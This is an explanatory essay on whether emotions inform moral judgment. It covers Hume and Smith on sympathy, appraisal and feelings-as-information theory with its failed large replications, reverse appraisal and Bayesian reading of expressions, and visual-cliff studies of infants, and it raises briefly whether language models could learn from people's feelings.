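# Emotions as Information, Sympathy, and Moral Perception in People and Machines

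## The claim that feelings inform us and spread between people

Philosophers in a tradition that goes back to the eighteenth-century Scots David Hume and Adam Smith argue that people know what matters in a situation, and what is right, partly through their emotions. People feel something in response to what happens, the feeling spreads to those around them, and the habit of approving and condemning grows from these exchanges. Psychologists have since taken over much of the subject and divided it into parts they can measure. Philosophers still disagree about whether feelings help people see what is right or mostly hinder them.

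In a weekly meeting, a colleague who has been talking freely falls silent, and her face flushes. An observer across the table feels uneasy before he knows why. The manager may have just presented her analysis as his own work. She may have spotted a mistake on her slide or read a bad message on her phone, or the room may simply be hot.

### Four claims about the meeting

It is tempting to tell this as one smooth story, in which her feeling reaches him and shows him that something is wrong. The story contains four separate claims:

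1. Her emotion carries information about the situation she is in.
2. Other people can read the emotion from her face, voice and posture.
3. Sympathy passes the feeling on, so that the observer comes to feel something of it himself.
4. The feeling he now shares helps him notice that someone has done a wrong.

An emotion can carry information in the way that smoke does. Smoke is evidence of fire, so a person who notices it can learn about the fire. But fear is sometimes a poor guide to danger. Kurth (2022), in *Emotion*, describes visitors to the Grand Canyon Skywalk, a glass platform about 4,000 feet above the canyon floor, who are terrified although they know that the platform is safe.

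Even if the manager did take credit for the colleague's work, and her anger is therefore a good guide, other people may not be able to tell that she is angry. She may keep her voice level and her face still. If her face does flush, the cause may be unclear, since people also redden from embarrassment or in a hot room. *Emotions, Moods, and Affective States* (Rust, 2026) notes that facial expressions and skin responses often don't correspond neatly to what people report feeling.

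The observer might also recognize her anger and feel nothing. He could infer it, much as someone might infer that a stranger is sad after hearing that they have depression. If he dislikes her, he might even enjoy her anger.

Catching the feeling also doesn't guarantee that he notices a wrong. If she flushed over a mistake on her own slide, he can fully share her embarrassment even though no one wronged her. If the manager did wrong her, the shared feeling may be so unpleasant that he thinks only about leaving the room. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy and Sympathy in Ethics* offers a similar reading of the parable of the Good Samaritan. The priest and the Levite arguably crossed the road because the beaten traveller's suffering overwhelmed them, not because they were cold.

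The four claims also do not each depend on the one before. The observer is uneasy before he has consciously interpreted anything, so a feeling can spread to someone before he understands it. He might also hear the manager take the credit and know at once that this was wrong, without relying on her face or any feeling of his own. Evidence for one claim therefore does not carry over to the next. For example, an experiment in which people catch each other's moods does not show whether this makes anyone a better judge of right and wrong.

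### Emotion, mood, affect

Theorists mostly agree about what a typical emotion contains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* (2018) gives the example of a hiker who suddenly meets a grizzly bear. The hiker evaluates the bear as dangerous and has an unpleasant feeling. The hiker's heart speeds up, eyelids rise, jaw drops, legs get ready to run, and attention fixes on the bear. Theorists have long disputed which of these parts are essential to an emotion, and the major theories differ mainly in the part they pick.

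An emotion is also about something, which can differ from what caused it. In Kurth's example, a person is angry about a remark, but the underlying cause is low blood sugar from a skipped lunch. This distinction causes problems later, because a person who feels an emotion does not automatically know what caused it. The observer in the meeting may attribute his unease to the colleague's silence when the cause is his third coffee.

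A mood lasts longer than an emotion and is, or seems to be, about nothing in particular. The DSM-III, the 1980 edition of the American psychiatric manual, likened emotions to weather and moods to climate. Usage has never fully settled. Rust reports that the American Psychological Association currently offers two definitions of mood, one of which describes a short-lived state. The word "affect" covers both emotions and moods. Affective states share valence, which is how pleasant or unpleasant a state is. Valence is nearly the only feature that researchers across the field accept as defining. Many add a second dimension, arousal, which is how activated a person is. Excitement and relaxation are both pleasant, but excitement is higher in arousal.

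Appraisal is the evaluation of an event, such as "this threatens me", that produces an emotion. It is often fast and unreflective. Appraisals explain why the same event can produce different emotions. A tiger on the path frightens people, but the same tiger may thrill them when they are safe on a safari. Psychologists tend to treat the appraisal as the cause of the emotion, while many philosophers have held that the emotion is itself a kind of evaluation. On either account, if the colleague's flush comes from anger, it traces back to her taking something as an offence. This link to appraisal is why we would expect emotions to carry information, and why that information is only as good as the appraisal. An emotion is fitting when its object really has the value that the emotion presents it as having. Fear fits danger, for example, and the colleague's anger is fitting only if somebody really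 did slight her.

Researchers also disagree about what the word "emotion" should mean. Some, including the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux, want to reserve it for conscious experiences. They would say that a rat that freezes at a threat shows "threat-related freezing behavior", and that we cannot tell from this behaviour whether the rat feels fear. Others reply that the study of memory is not held to so high a standard, since scientists accept evidence of memory in monkeys without asking what the monkeys experience. The argument has been about animals and infants, but it applies to anything that behaves emotionally and cannot give a report of its experience that others have reason to trust.

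### Sympathy, empathy and contagion

"Sympathy" now usually means feeling sorry for someone, but Hume and Smith used the word more broadly, for the process by which one person comes to feel what another feels or would feel. In *Of the love of fame*, a section of *A Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume described a propensity "to receive by communication" other people's inclinations and sentiments, even when they differ from our own. Smith was explicit about the change of meaning. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), he kept "pity" and "compassion" for fellow-feeling with sorrow and used "sympathy" for fellow-feeling "with any passion whatever", including joy and resentment.

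Much of this is now called empathy, a word neither man had. The psychologist Edward Titchener introduced it into English in 1909 to translate the German *Einfühlung*, "feeling into". Its match with "sympathy" is imperfect. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists at least four meanings of "sympathy" in Hume alone: the communication of feeling in general, catching a feeling without thinking of its source, the power of suggestion, and something close to benevolence. In what follows, "sympathy" has the old, broad sense of coming to feel what another feels, and never means pity.

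The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy* describes four responses that psychologists distinguish. Emotional contagion is catching another person's emotion automatically, without imagining that person's situation. People in a panicking crowd begin to panic, and each experiences the panic as their own. A newborn that cries when another newborn cries is probably doing the same. Empathy in the stricter sense requires knowing that the feeling began with someone else and keeping attention on that person. Empathic concern is caring about another's welfare, and it doesn't require sharing the other's feeling, since recognising that someone is in need may be enough. Personal distress is also a response to another's trouble, but people who experience it feel bad for themselves.

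The observer's unease could be any of these. If he has only caught the tension in the room, it is contagion. If he thinks about how the moment must be for her, it becomes empathy, and if he wants to help, it becomes concern. If he wishes the meeting would end, it is personal distress. These states often occur together, which makes them hard to separate in a laboratory, and early researchers tended not to try. The differences still matter for the moral question, because personal distress gives him a reason to look away, while concern makes him look closer. Sharing a feeling also does not reliably lead to caring about the person. Nurses and others in the helping professions, for example, sometimes suffer compassion fatigue from constant exposure to suffering.

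If she is angry and the observer is uneasy, they have different feelings. Some theorists count a response as empathy only if the two people are in very similar states. The psychologist Martin Hoffman required only that the observer's feeling suit the other person's situation better than the observer's own. By that standard, someone who feels sad for a child who is playing happily, unaware of being seriously ill, is empathising. The observer's unease in the meeting passes Hoffman's test but probably fails the stricter one, so whether a feeling "spread" depends in part on which definition a researcher uses.

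### Moral perception

Moral perception is noticing that something is wrong, cruel or kind in a particular situation without inferring it from a principle. In *Moral Perception Defended*, the philosopher Robert Audi (2015) distinguishes it from merely perceiving a deed that happens to be wrong, which a dog can do. A dog in the meeting room could hear the manager take the credit, but moral perception also requires registering that this is wrong.

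There is little doubt that people form moral beliefs on the spot. Kauppinen's *Moral Perception*, a review of Audi's book of the same name, gives the example of seeing a teenager drown a hamster and immediately thinking, without conscious inference, that this is wrong. The dispute is over what justifies the belief. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Perception* examines the proposal that the ordinary senses can justify it directly, much as seeing a cat on the mat justifies believing that a cat is there. It leaves aside a rival proposal, that people perceive right and wrong through emotion itself.

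### Sentimentalism and its rationalist rival

Moral sentimentalism is the view that moral judgment depends on feeling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism* (2014) introduces it with a story from the primatologist Frans de Waal. J., a handyman in a French seaside town, spends a whole day fitting a neighbour's skylight, work worth more than six hundred euros, and asks for nothing. The neighbour and his wife eat lunch without offering him any. A few days later the neighbour suggests they take a scuba course together, which costs about 150 euros. J. says he would love to but can't afford it, and the neighbour goes alone. Most people who hear this feel some hostility to the neighbour and also think he acted wrongly, and sentimentalists hold that the feeling drives the judgment. Hume's best-known argument for the view is that moral judgments move people to act and reasoning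 alone never does, so moral judgments are not conclusions of reasoning. Kauppinen (2012), in *Sentimentalism*, points out that Hume never rules out the possibility that a process that does not motivate anyone might still produce a judgment that does.

Rationalists, of whom Kant is the classic example, hold that people can reach moral knowledge by reasoning, and that feelings at most help or disturb it. The philosopher Joshua May defended this view in 2018 using experiments. Researchers have tried to shift moral judgments with incidental emotions, such as disgust at a foul smell, which are caused by something other than the act being judged. The effects have been small. Judgments do respond to whether an agent acted intentionally and whether the agent used personal force, which looks to May like reasoning, though often fast and unconscious. Sentimentalists reply that their case doesn't depend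 on incidental emotions. They point out that people condemn the sort of thing that independently makes them angry, and argue that rationalists must treat this match as a coincidence. The reply has some force, but a rationalist can say that being cheated is bad for the person cheated, and that anger and reason could both respond to that. Hume, himself a sentimentalist, accepted that much reasoning often has to come before the feeling.

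### Causing, justifying and constituting a judgment

Much of this disagreement is about what "depends on" means. In the weakest sense, it means only that feelings cause moral judgments. The psychologists Thalia Wheatley and Jonathan Haidt hypnotised people to feel disgust at an arbitrary word such as "often". Those people then rated innocent actions as morally suspicious when the description contained the word. Kauppinen observes that rationalists can accept that disgust caused these bad judgments, because they have always said that emotions distort judgment.

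Whether feelings justify moral judgments is a separate question from whether they cause them. Kurth describes a woman, Maria, who hears a crash downstairs, feels afraid, and thinks "I'm in danger!" We can ask whether the fear caused the belief or the belief caused the fear, but we can also ask whether her fear gives her a reason to think she is in danger. Similarly, the observer's unease may well prompt the thought that the manager has done something wrong, but it remains to be shown that the unease is evidence for that thought.

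The strongest claim is that feelings constitute moral judgments, so that thinking an act wrong is, at least in part, having a feeling or attitude against it. A simple version cannot easily explain why people often make moral judgments without feeling much. Smith himself thought we make most of our moral judgments by applying general rules built up from earlier emotional responses. More careful versions can explain this. For the philosopher Allan Gibbard, to think stealing wrong is to think that guilt and resentment over stealing make sense, and a person can think that while feeling neither.

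These positions are logically independent. The claim that a shared feeling helps the observer notice a wrong is weaker than full sentimentalism. A rationalist could accept it by holding that unease draws the observer's attention to the situation, and that he then uses reason to judge whether it is wrong.

Language models are programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce new text. The question arises for machines because these models reply to people's angry, frightened and grateful sentences in emotional language, though nobody has established that they feel anything. A system that feels nothing cannot make a moral judgment if such a judgment is itself a feeling. But if feelings are evidence, the system might still learn from people's feelings.

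## What an emotion tells the person who has it

The colleague in the meeting hears her manager present her analysis as his own, and her face flushes. On the account that most emotion psychologists accept in outline, she first evaluates the remark against her goals, which include getting credit for her work. The evaluation takes a moment, and she need not put any of it into words. It produces both her anger and the flush. She can then use the anger as a summary of the evaluation: something has gone against her, and her manager is responsible.

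She can learn something from the feeling, even though the evaluation behind it was her own, because people do not have a clear view of their own appraisals. She may notice that she is angry before she can say what was bad about the remark, much as a reader can sense that a sentence is ungrammatical before finding the mistake. She can use the feeling quickly, but it is hard to check because she feels the result of the appraisal without knowing how she reached it.

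### The appraisals behind anger, sadness, fear and guilt

Appraisal theorists hold that each kind of emotion has its own typical pattern of evaluation. Schwarz (2010), in *Feelings-as-Information Theory*, traces both anger and sadness to a loss or a missing reward. People feel angry when they attribute it to something another agent did, and sad when they blame no agent. They feel fear when they see a threat to something they care about and are unsure they can avert it, and guilt when they think they have harmed someone or broken a standard they accept. The psychologist Richard Lazarus, who did much to establish the theory, summarized each pattern as a theme: a demeaning offence for anger, an irrevocable loss for sadness, overwhelming physical danger for fright, and having transgressed a moral imperative for guilt.

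The same minute in the meeting could produce any of these emotions. The colleague is angry if she thinks the manager took her credit. She is sad if she thinks the credit is gone and that large companies are like that. She may be afraid if she now expects the promotion committee to overlook her. And she may feel guilty if a junior assistant did half the analysis and she never mentioned him either. All of these feelings are unpleasant, so valence alone would not separate them. They differ in who she thinks is responsible and whether she thinks the harm is already done.

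People also seem to use the specific emotion they feel when they judge other things. Dacher Keltner and colleagues found in 1993 that angry people tended to blame other people for events, while sad people tended to blame circumstances, although both groups felt bad.

The evidence for these patterns is weaker than their neatness suggests. Researchers have often collected it by asking people to remember a time when they were angry or guilty and rate how they saw the situation. Someone who answers "another person was to blame" may be reporting what caused the anger, or only what the word "anger" means. The emotion can also come before the appraisal, as when someone who is already irritated looks for someone to blame. Appraisal theory is better supported as a description of what each emotion implies about a situation than as a claim that the appraisal always comes first.

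Moods provide less information than emotions do. A mood has no clear object, so in Schwarz's view it conveys little beyond its valence. Someone in a bad mood can gather that something may be wrong, but not what it is.

### "How do I feel about it?"

Experiments in the 1970s showed that people like a stranger more if they feel good when they meet, even when the stranger has nothing to do with the feeling. Gerald Clore, a psychologist at the University of Illinois who had worked on this research, began to doubt that it offered a complete explanation. In *Mood as Information*, a 2003 account of their early work, Schwarz and Clore recall that he asked why we don't all fall in love with the paymaster, since payday is pleasant and the paymaster is always there.

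Clore and Norbert Schwarz developed an answer that became feelings-as-information theory. When people judge something, they ask themselves, usually without noticing, "How do I feel about it?" and take the answer as evidence about the thing. They stop doing this when they believe the feeling came from somewhere else. For example, people know why they feel good on payday, so they don't take the feeling as evidence about the paymaster.

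Schwarz illustrates the difference between integral and incidental feelings with Tom, who feels good when he sees Susan. If Susan causes the feeling, it is integral to his judgment of her, and he has reason to take it into account. If the fine weather causes it, it is incidental, and using it to judge Susan will mislead him. Tom cannot easily tell which, because people are more sensitive to their feelings than to where the feelings come from. They tend to assume that whatever they feel is about whatever they are attending to. Schwarz and Clore add that Tom can make this assumption without consciously thinking "Susan is making me happy". A feeling that comes to mind while he considers Susan seems relevant unless something special makes him doubt it.

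Clinical psychologists describe a similar habit called emotional reasoning, in which a person feels anxious and concludes that there must be danger. *Emotional Reasoning and Psychopathology* treats both habits as the same mechanism, in which people take an emotion as information about a situation that did not produce it.

An emotion should be less prone to this kind of mistake than a mood, because it has an object. We say a person is "in" a bad mood but angry "about" something. Schwarz and Clore suggest that anger may affect unrelated judgments most easily once it has faded into a general irritation with no target. But this can't explain every case, because anger can also have a clear object that is the wrong one, as when a person who skipped lunch gets angry about a remark.

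A feeling can mislead someone even when they are right about its source. When Schwarz calls integral feelings valid information, he means information about the person's own response. Tom learns that Susan pleases him, which is some evidence about Susan but does not settle what she is like. The terrified visitors on the glass platform over the Grand Canyon are right about the source of their fear, but the fear does not fit their situation. A feeling can therefore mislead people either because they mistake its cause or because the appraisal behind it is wrong. Research on misattribution deals only with mistakes about the cause.

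What people conclude from a feeling also depends on the question they are trying to answer, so the theory does not predict that a good mood always leads to a favorable judgment. In experiments by Leonard Martin and colleagues, people who felt happy after reading a story that was meant to be sad concluded that it was a poor sad story. Martin took this to mean that a good feeling can convey something bad. Schwarz and Clore reply that the happy feeling still showed the readers that they had enjoyed the story, and that only the standard for judging it had changed, just as a sweet cookie makes a bad salty snack. *The Arithmetic of Emotion* describes a related study that put people in a pleasant or an unpleasant room. Those in the pleasant room rated their lives as a whole more highly but their own housing lower, presumably because it looked shabby by comparison.

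### The monkey room and the weather calls

The theory had to be tested against a simpler idea, proposed by Gordon Bower, Alice Isen and other psychologists, that moods affect judgment through memory. On this account, a sad person judges life to be worse because they remember more sad things. Both accounts predict that sad people will rate their lives lower, but they differ on what happens when a sad person has a reason to discount the feeling. If people use the feeling itself as evidence, that reason should remove its influence, whereas the memory account predicts no change because the sad memories are still there.

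*Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being* (Schwarz and Clore, 1983) reports two experiments along these lines. In the first, held in a small, dark, soundproofed room, 61 undergraduates wrote vivid descriptions of a recent happy or sad event. The experimenters said the study was about memory for sounds, played some piano notes, and introduced the writing task as a way to fill the wait before a recognition test. They told some students that earlier participants had felt tense and depressed in the room, told others that earlier participants had felt elated, and told a control group nothing about how the room made people feel. Then they asked the students how satisfied they were with their lives.

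Students who wrote about sad events rated their lives lower than those who wrote about happy ones. But sad students who thought the room was depressing didn't show this drop. They seem to have blamed the room for their mood and judged their lives on other grounds. Sad students who thought the room should have cheered them up rated their lives lower still, as if feeling bad despite the room made the feeling better evidence about their lives. Memory alone can't easily explain these differences, since all the sad students had just gone over a sad event in detail.

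In the second experiment, held outside the laboratory, an interviewer pretending to call from out of town phoned 84 people on sunny or rainy days, using numbers from the student directory. The sunny days were the first two of spring after a long grey spell, and the rainy days came several days into a new period of low cloud. People reported more satisfaction with their lives on the sunny days. If the interviewer first asked, "By the way, how's the weather down there?", the effect of the rain disappeared. In a third version, included in case the casual question failed, the interviewer said outright that the study was about weather and mood.

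In both experiments, pointing people to an outside cause for their mood changed how they rated their lives only if the mood was bad. Happy students rated their lives highly whatever they believed about the room, and asking about the weather did not lower ratings on sunny days. Schwarz and Clore first proposed that people usually feel mildly good, so they look for an explanation when they feel bad. If sad people are busy explaining their mood, they should have less attention left for other tasks. But when Schwarz and colleagues tested this in 1990 by giving people strong and weak arguments to read, sad participants weighed the arguments more carefully than happy ones did.

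Schwarz then revised the theory to say that people in a bad mood treat their situation as problematic and think in more detail, including about where the mood came from, while people in a good mood treat their situation as safe and look less closely. The revision fits the lopsided findings of 1983, but Schwarz made it after seeing them, so they support it less than a successful prediction would.

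Knowing the theory does not seem to help much in the moment. In *Incidental feelings*, Schwarz (2009) admits that gloomy skies still affect him some 25 years after he studied this. A person has to think of the weather while making the judgment, and knowing that weather can matter does not ensure this. People who do suspect their feelings can also overcorrect. Someone with little other information may reason that the room is making life look bad and adjust their judgment upward too much.

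### Larger samples

With 61 students and six combinations of mood and warning, the study had about ten students per combination. Later studies of mood and life satisfaction were about as small, averaging 11 people per condition according to Lucas (2018) in *Reevaluating the Strengths and Weaknesses of Self-Report Measures of Subjective Well-Being*. The effects they reported were very large. Psychologists measure the gap between two groups by dividing the difference between their averages by the typical spread of scores, and call the result *d*. By a common rule of thumb, a *d* of 0.8 is large. The published effects of mood on life satisfaction ranged from 1 to 2.5.

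Lucas gives a reason to distrust these numbers even before anyone repeats the studies. Writing about a sad event can lower a person's rating of their life only by changing their mood. If the writing shifts mood by one standard deviation, and a mood shift of that size moves life satisfaction by 0.3 standard deviations, then the effect on life satisfaction should be smaller than the effect on mood. But the published effects on life satisfaction were at least as large as the usual effects of such exercises on mood.

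Yap and colleagues then ran nine replications, published in 2017. Each had 118 to 401 participants, five to ten times as many as the originals. Most found no significant effect. The pooled effect size was about *d* = 0.15, less than a tenth of the earlier average. On the weather study's ten-point scale, this would be roughly a quarter of a point.

Small samples can explain much of the gap. With 11 people in each of two groups, a difference has to reach a *d* of about 0.9 to pass the usual test of significance. If the true effect is 0.15, any study of that size with a significant result in the right direction will overstate the effect about sixfold or more. Journals that print mainly significant results will therefore report mostly large effects, even if every researcher is honest.

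Simonsohn (2015) raises a separate objection to the weather study in *Rain & Happiness*, a post on the research-methods blog Data Colada. He points out that the difference between sunny and rainy days in 1983 was 1.7 points on a ten-point scale, larger than the gap in life satisfaction between people who married in the past year and people who were widowed, which is about 1.5. He also compares the result with an Australian household survey that other researchers had matched to weather records. With 90,000 observations, the effect of the weather was, in his words, "basically zero". Lucas and a colleague also found no effect in a sample of almost a million Americans, even on days that were unusually sunny or cloudy for the season.

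*Subjective wellbeing* (Feddersen, Metcalfe and Wooden, 2016) describes its result from the Australian data differently, as "robust evidence" that day-to-day weather affects life satisfaction. Both descriptions can be true, because a survey of that size can reliably detect an effect far too small to matter to anyone. The Australian result does not support a difference of 1.7 points.

Schwarz defended the original work in an email to Simonsohn, objecting that the 1983 study was about the misattribution of mood and that the large surveys do not measure mood at all. This is a fair point about what the surveys can test. Yarkoni (2015), in *the mysterious inefficacy of weather*, asks why studies have mostly failed to find that weather affects mood. If it barely does, a null result in Australia shows only that weather is a poor way to change people's moods. But Simonsohn argues that if weather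 hardly affects mood, it is hard to see how it could have changed life satisfaction by 1.7 points in the original study.

A second reply is that the surveys did not recreate the original conditions. The fiftieth sunny day of an Australian summer is unlike the first one after an Illinois winter. Schwarz and Fritz Strack made a similar argument about another of Schwarz's studies in *Does Merely Going Through the Same Moves Make for a "Direct" Replication?* They complain that a replication team reused answer options built around how often Germans did something in 1983, although the people in the new samples did it twice as often. The options therefore no longer meant the same thing to those answering.

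Simonsohn replies that the first days of spring did not drive the weather result, because the group that stood out was phoned on rainy days, with no mention of the weather, and those days resembled the days before them. This argument depends on using the people who were asked about the weather as the baseline, since nobody was phoned on a day of middling weather. But a direct check of the American data found no larger effect on unseasonable days.

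Survey respondents had also answered many questions before they reached the one about their lives, so they might already have attributed their mood to something else. Simonsohn responds that the Illinois students had also been up for hours before the phone call, judging their classes and friends on a rainy day. Schwarz and Clore declined to comment within his post. Their 2016 reply, *Evaluating Psychological Research Requires More Than Attention to the N*, discusses the link between mood and weather and the intensity of the moods involved.

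These replies are much weaker against the nine replications by Yap and colleagues, which tested mood itself and not just the weather. Other work supports their findings. Michael Eid and Ed Diener followed people for three months and found that their moods varied a good deal while their life satisfaction did not. The experiments in *The Influence of Affective State on Subjective-Report Measurements* put most participants in a good or bad mood, but this had little or no effect on how they described their work, health and personality. Negatively worded questions and those about job satisfaction or support from co-workers may have been exceptions, though with so many separate tests, some of these effects could be due to chance.

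### What survives

The large mood effects reported in the 1980s should be set aside, but this does not refute the theory of how feelings inform judgment, and its critics agree. Simonsohn writes that his evidence does not imply that the theory is wrong. Lucas thinks the processes the theory describes can probably influence judgments of life satisfaction, but disputes how much.

One reason to keep the two apart is that life satisfaction is a hard case for the theory. People know a great deal about their own lives, and many may recall an opinion they already hold. Schwarz used this point to explain why the students who discounted their mood still gave sensible answers. The observer in the meeting has known about the incident for only a few seconds and has no settled opinion of it, so his feeling could influence his judgment more. That is a reasonable extension of the theory, but the studies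 of life satisfaction do not test it, and the small effects of incidental disgust on moral judgment are some evidence against it.

The theory could become too hard to disprove, because when mood has no effect, a defender can always say that people had other information or had already attributed the mood to something else. It remains testable because it predicts that an effect of mood should vanish when people learn that the mood has an irrelevant cause. Unfortunately, testing this prediction now takes very large samples. A study needs about 700 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a *d* of 0.15. Showing that a remark about the weather removes the effect would take about 1,400 in each of four groups, whereas the groups in 1983 had fewer than 20.

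*Ambiguity Processing Bias Induced by Depressed Mood Is Associated with Diminished Pleasantness* provides more recent evidence on how mood affects judgment. About 120 participants judged whether an ambiguous cue meant punishment. Those in a sad mood found the cues less pleasant, and people who found them less pleasant were more likely to expect punishment. We would expect this if people were consulting their feelings about the cue. But the researchers did not change the pleasantness directly, so people may have disliked the cue because they expected punishment.

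Nearly all of this research is about feelings that mislead people, so it can't show that people decide better with feelings than without them. The best-known evidence for that claim comes from the neurologist Antonio Damasio and his somatic marker hypothesis. *The feeling of throwing good money after bad* summarises the hypothesis as saying that people learn over a lifetime to associate the outcomes they imagine with good or bad feelings, which are linked to states of the body, and that a bad feeling works as an alarm. Damasio's group tested the idea with the Iowa gambling task, in which players draw cards from four decks. Two decks pay $100 a card but lose money over time because of penalties, while the other two pay $50 a card and make money overall. In 1997 the group reported that healthy players began to avoid the bad decks, and to sweat slightly when about to draw from them, before they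 could explain what was wrong with them. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, did not sweat in advance and kept choosing badly. Later experiments weakened both findings. Tiago Maia and James McClelland questioned players more closely in 2004 and found that those who chose well could usually already say which decks were better. In 2005 Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah reordered the cards so that the bad decks no longer began with a run of wins, and patients with the same kind of damage then played about as well as healthy people. The patients in the original task may have chosen badly because they had trouble giving up a first impression, not because they lacked a bodily alarm. Damasio could still be right that such feelings guide good decisions, but the gambling task is weak evidence for it.

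## What an emotion tells the people who see it

The colleague whose manager has just presented her analysis as his own can learn from her anger by feeling it, but an observer across the table has only her affective signals. These are the outward signs of an emotion that other people can use as evidence, in this case a flushed face and a sudden silence. The observer can infer from them what probably happened without sharing her anger, just as a doctor can infer an infection from a rash without being infected.

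### From the face back to the event

An observer who knows which appraisals lead to which emotions, and how those emotions look, can infer from a person's expression how she appraises her situation. Psychologists call this reverse appraisal. Her anger gives him a reason to look for an offender, while sadness suggests only that she has lost something. Hareli and Hess (2019), in *The Reverse Engineering of Emotions*, add that an angry person thinks she has the power to respond, whereas a sad person thinks she can do little.

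People seem to know these links without any training. In 1982 Bernard Weiner and colleagues asked people what a teacher thought had caused a student's failure, varying only the teacher's emotional reaction. If the teacher was angry, people inferred that the teacher thought the student hadn't tried. If the teacher showed pity, they inferred that the teacher thought the student lacked ability, and if the teacher showed guilt, that the teacher accepted responsibility.

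Observers can learn a social rule from other people's emotional reactions. Hareli, Kafetsios and Hess (2015), in *A cross-cultural study on emotion expression and the learning of social norms*, showed 1,135 people in Germany, Greece, Israel and the United States three photographs of a tea ceremony in an unfamiliar charitable order. Two members held the cup in the same way. The third held it differently, with one hand instead of two or the reverse, and the others looked angry, sad or neutral. In all four countries, participants took anger as a stronger sign of a broken rule than sadness or a neutral face. They could have worked out the rule from the first two members' matching behavior, but the onlookers' anger made it easier to see.

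An observer first infers how the other person sees the event, and that person may be mistaken. Perhaps the manager credited the colleague on an earlier slide, but she was looking for a cable and missed it. The observer would then be right about her appraisal but wrong about the manager. People sometimes allow for such mistakes. When Hess and Hareli showed participants someone reacting with fear to a cute kitten, the participants concluded that the person had a cat phobia, not that the kitten was dangerous.

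An observer may not need to name an emotion to learn from it. Hareli and Hess suggest that a single cue, such as a lowered brow, can convey that something is in the person's way, even if the observer can't tell whether the person is angry or just concentrating. In an experiment with faint, mixed expressions, the intensities of all the emotions that people saw in a face predicted their inferences better than the single best-fitting label did.

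It is harder to show that people reason through appraisals. Hareli and Hess asked participants to imagine interviewing a job candidate who recalled reacting to a failure with anger, sadness or no emotion. Participants rated the candidate's character and how they thought the candidate had seen the failure. The ratings of how the candidate had seen the failure statistically accounted for part of the character ratings. For example, participants thought the angry candidate had found the failure more unpleasant, and this went with seeing the candidate as more self-confident. But participants gave both sets of ratings for the same person, so they may have formed an impression first and supplied the appraisals to match. Hareli and Hess also accept that some inferences are learned associations, as when people see a stranger in a rage and assume he is violent.

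### How much one expression is worth

An expression is evidence for a wrong to the extent that it is more common when someone has been wronged than when no one has. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence, makes this exact:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(expression if wronged) / P(expression if not wronged)

The prior odds are the observer's odds before he sees the expression, and the posterior odds are those afterwards. Suppose that before the colleague flushes, the observer puts the chance that someone has just wronged her at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. She would flush and fall silent 60% of the time if someone had wronged her, and 15% of the time otherwise, because of a mistake on a slide, a bad message or a hot room. The ratio is 60/15, or 4, so the odds rise to 4 to 9, or a probability of about 31%. It is still more likely than not that nobody wronged her.

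Now suppose the expression is easy to fake, and people in this office often put on a hurt look to embarrass a rival. It still appears 60% of the time after a real wrong, but it now appears 50% of the time without one. The ratio falls to 1.2, and seeing the look raises the probability of a real wrong only from 10% to about 12%. The look is weaker evidence because it has become common when no one has been wronged. This is a reason to give more weight to a blush, which few people can produce at will, than to a scowl. People seem to discount displays they distrust. Katharine Greenaway and colleagues found that observers normally thought winners who showed joy and pride were more competent, but stopped doing so when they had reason to think the display was inauthentic.

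The observer's conclusion depends as much on his starting estimate as on her face. If the manager has taken credit for other people's work before, the observer might reasonably start at 50%, and the same flush, with the original ratio of 4, would raise his estimate to 80%. Two people can therefore see the same face and properly reach different conclusions. A calm face is also evidence. On the original numbers, she stays calm 40% of the time when wronged and 85% of the time when not, so seeing no reaction should lower his estimate from 10% to about 5%.

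These numbers are invented, and nobody at a meeting could measure them. The 60% also combines the chances that she notices the slight, minds it and lets it show.

### Infants at the edge of a drop

People start using other people's faces as evidence in infancy. Infants look at an adult's reaction to decide how to treat something unfamiliar, which developmental psychologists call social referencing. In the best-known demonstration, *Maternal Emotional Signaling* (Sorce and colleagues, 1985), 12-month-olds who could crawl were placed on a "visual cliff", a sheet of safety glass over an apparent drop of 30 centimetres. Each infant's mother stood on the far side and held either a happy or a fearful expression. 74% of the infants crossed when their mothers looked happy, but none of the 17 whose mothers looked afraid did.

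Infants sometimes disregard a caregiver's fear. *Visual Cliff Experiment*, a teaching page from I-LABS, a research institute at the University of Washington, describes a version of the experiment with a drop of only a few centimetres. Nearly 75% of those infants never looked at their caregiver, and the ones who looked and saw fear crossed anyway.

*Decisions at the Brink* (Karasik, Tamis-LeMonda and Adolph, 2016) raises several problems with the original study. About 40% of the infants dropped out, possibly because a mother's frozen face is upsetting. Each infant had only one trial. Of the 17 who saw fear, 11 went over the edge onto the glass before turning back, and would have fallen without it. Most crawlers of that age also treat a real 30-centimetre drop as dangerous, although that height was supposed to be ambiguous.

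Karasik and colleagues therefore tested 30 infants on a real drop of adjustable height, with an experimenter ready to catch them. They first found the largest drop each infant could manage, which averaged 12 centimetres for experienced 12-month-old crawlers, 16 for experienced 18-month-old walkers and 5 for 12-month-olds who had just begun to walk. Then the mothers encouraged or discouraged their infants at various heights, using their voices and gestures as well as their faces. The 18-month-olds followed their mothers' advice only at the height that was just within their ability. They walked down tiny drops even when discouraged and refused large ones even when encouraged. The experienced crawlers were almost as selective. But the new walkers tried to walk over a 90-centimetre drop on 45% of trials when their mothers encouraged them and on 30% when their mothers discouraged them.

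The experienced infants' behaviour fits the formula well, although nobody supposes that they calculate. A signal with a ratio of 4 moves a belief from 50% to 80%, but from 1% only to about 4%. So it makes sense to rely on someone else's reaction when your own evidence is unclear. In an earlier study, 18-month-olds wearing slippery Teflon-soled shoes deferred to their mothers even on gentle slopes that they normally walked down without help.

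A parent's fear has a real but modest effect on infants across the wider literature. *Parent to Offspring Fear Transmission via Modeling in Early Life* (Nimphy, Venetikidi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 23 studies of how infants up to 30 months old reacted to a stranger, a toy or a drop after a parent showed fear of it. The effect, measured with Hedges' *g* (a version of *d* adjusted for small samples), was 0.39 for the infants' own fear and 0.46 for avoidance, far from the all-or-nothing result on the visual cliff. Only six of 17 studies found a significant effect on fear, and 11 of 21 on avoidance. Nearly all the studies also compared a fearful parent with a cheerful one rather than a neutral one, so some of the difference may come from the cheerful parent encouraging the infants.

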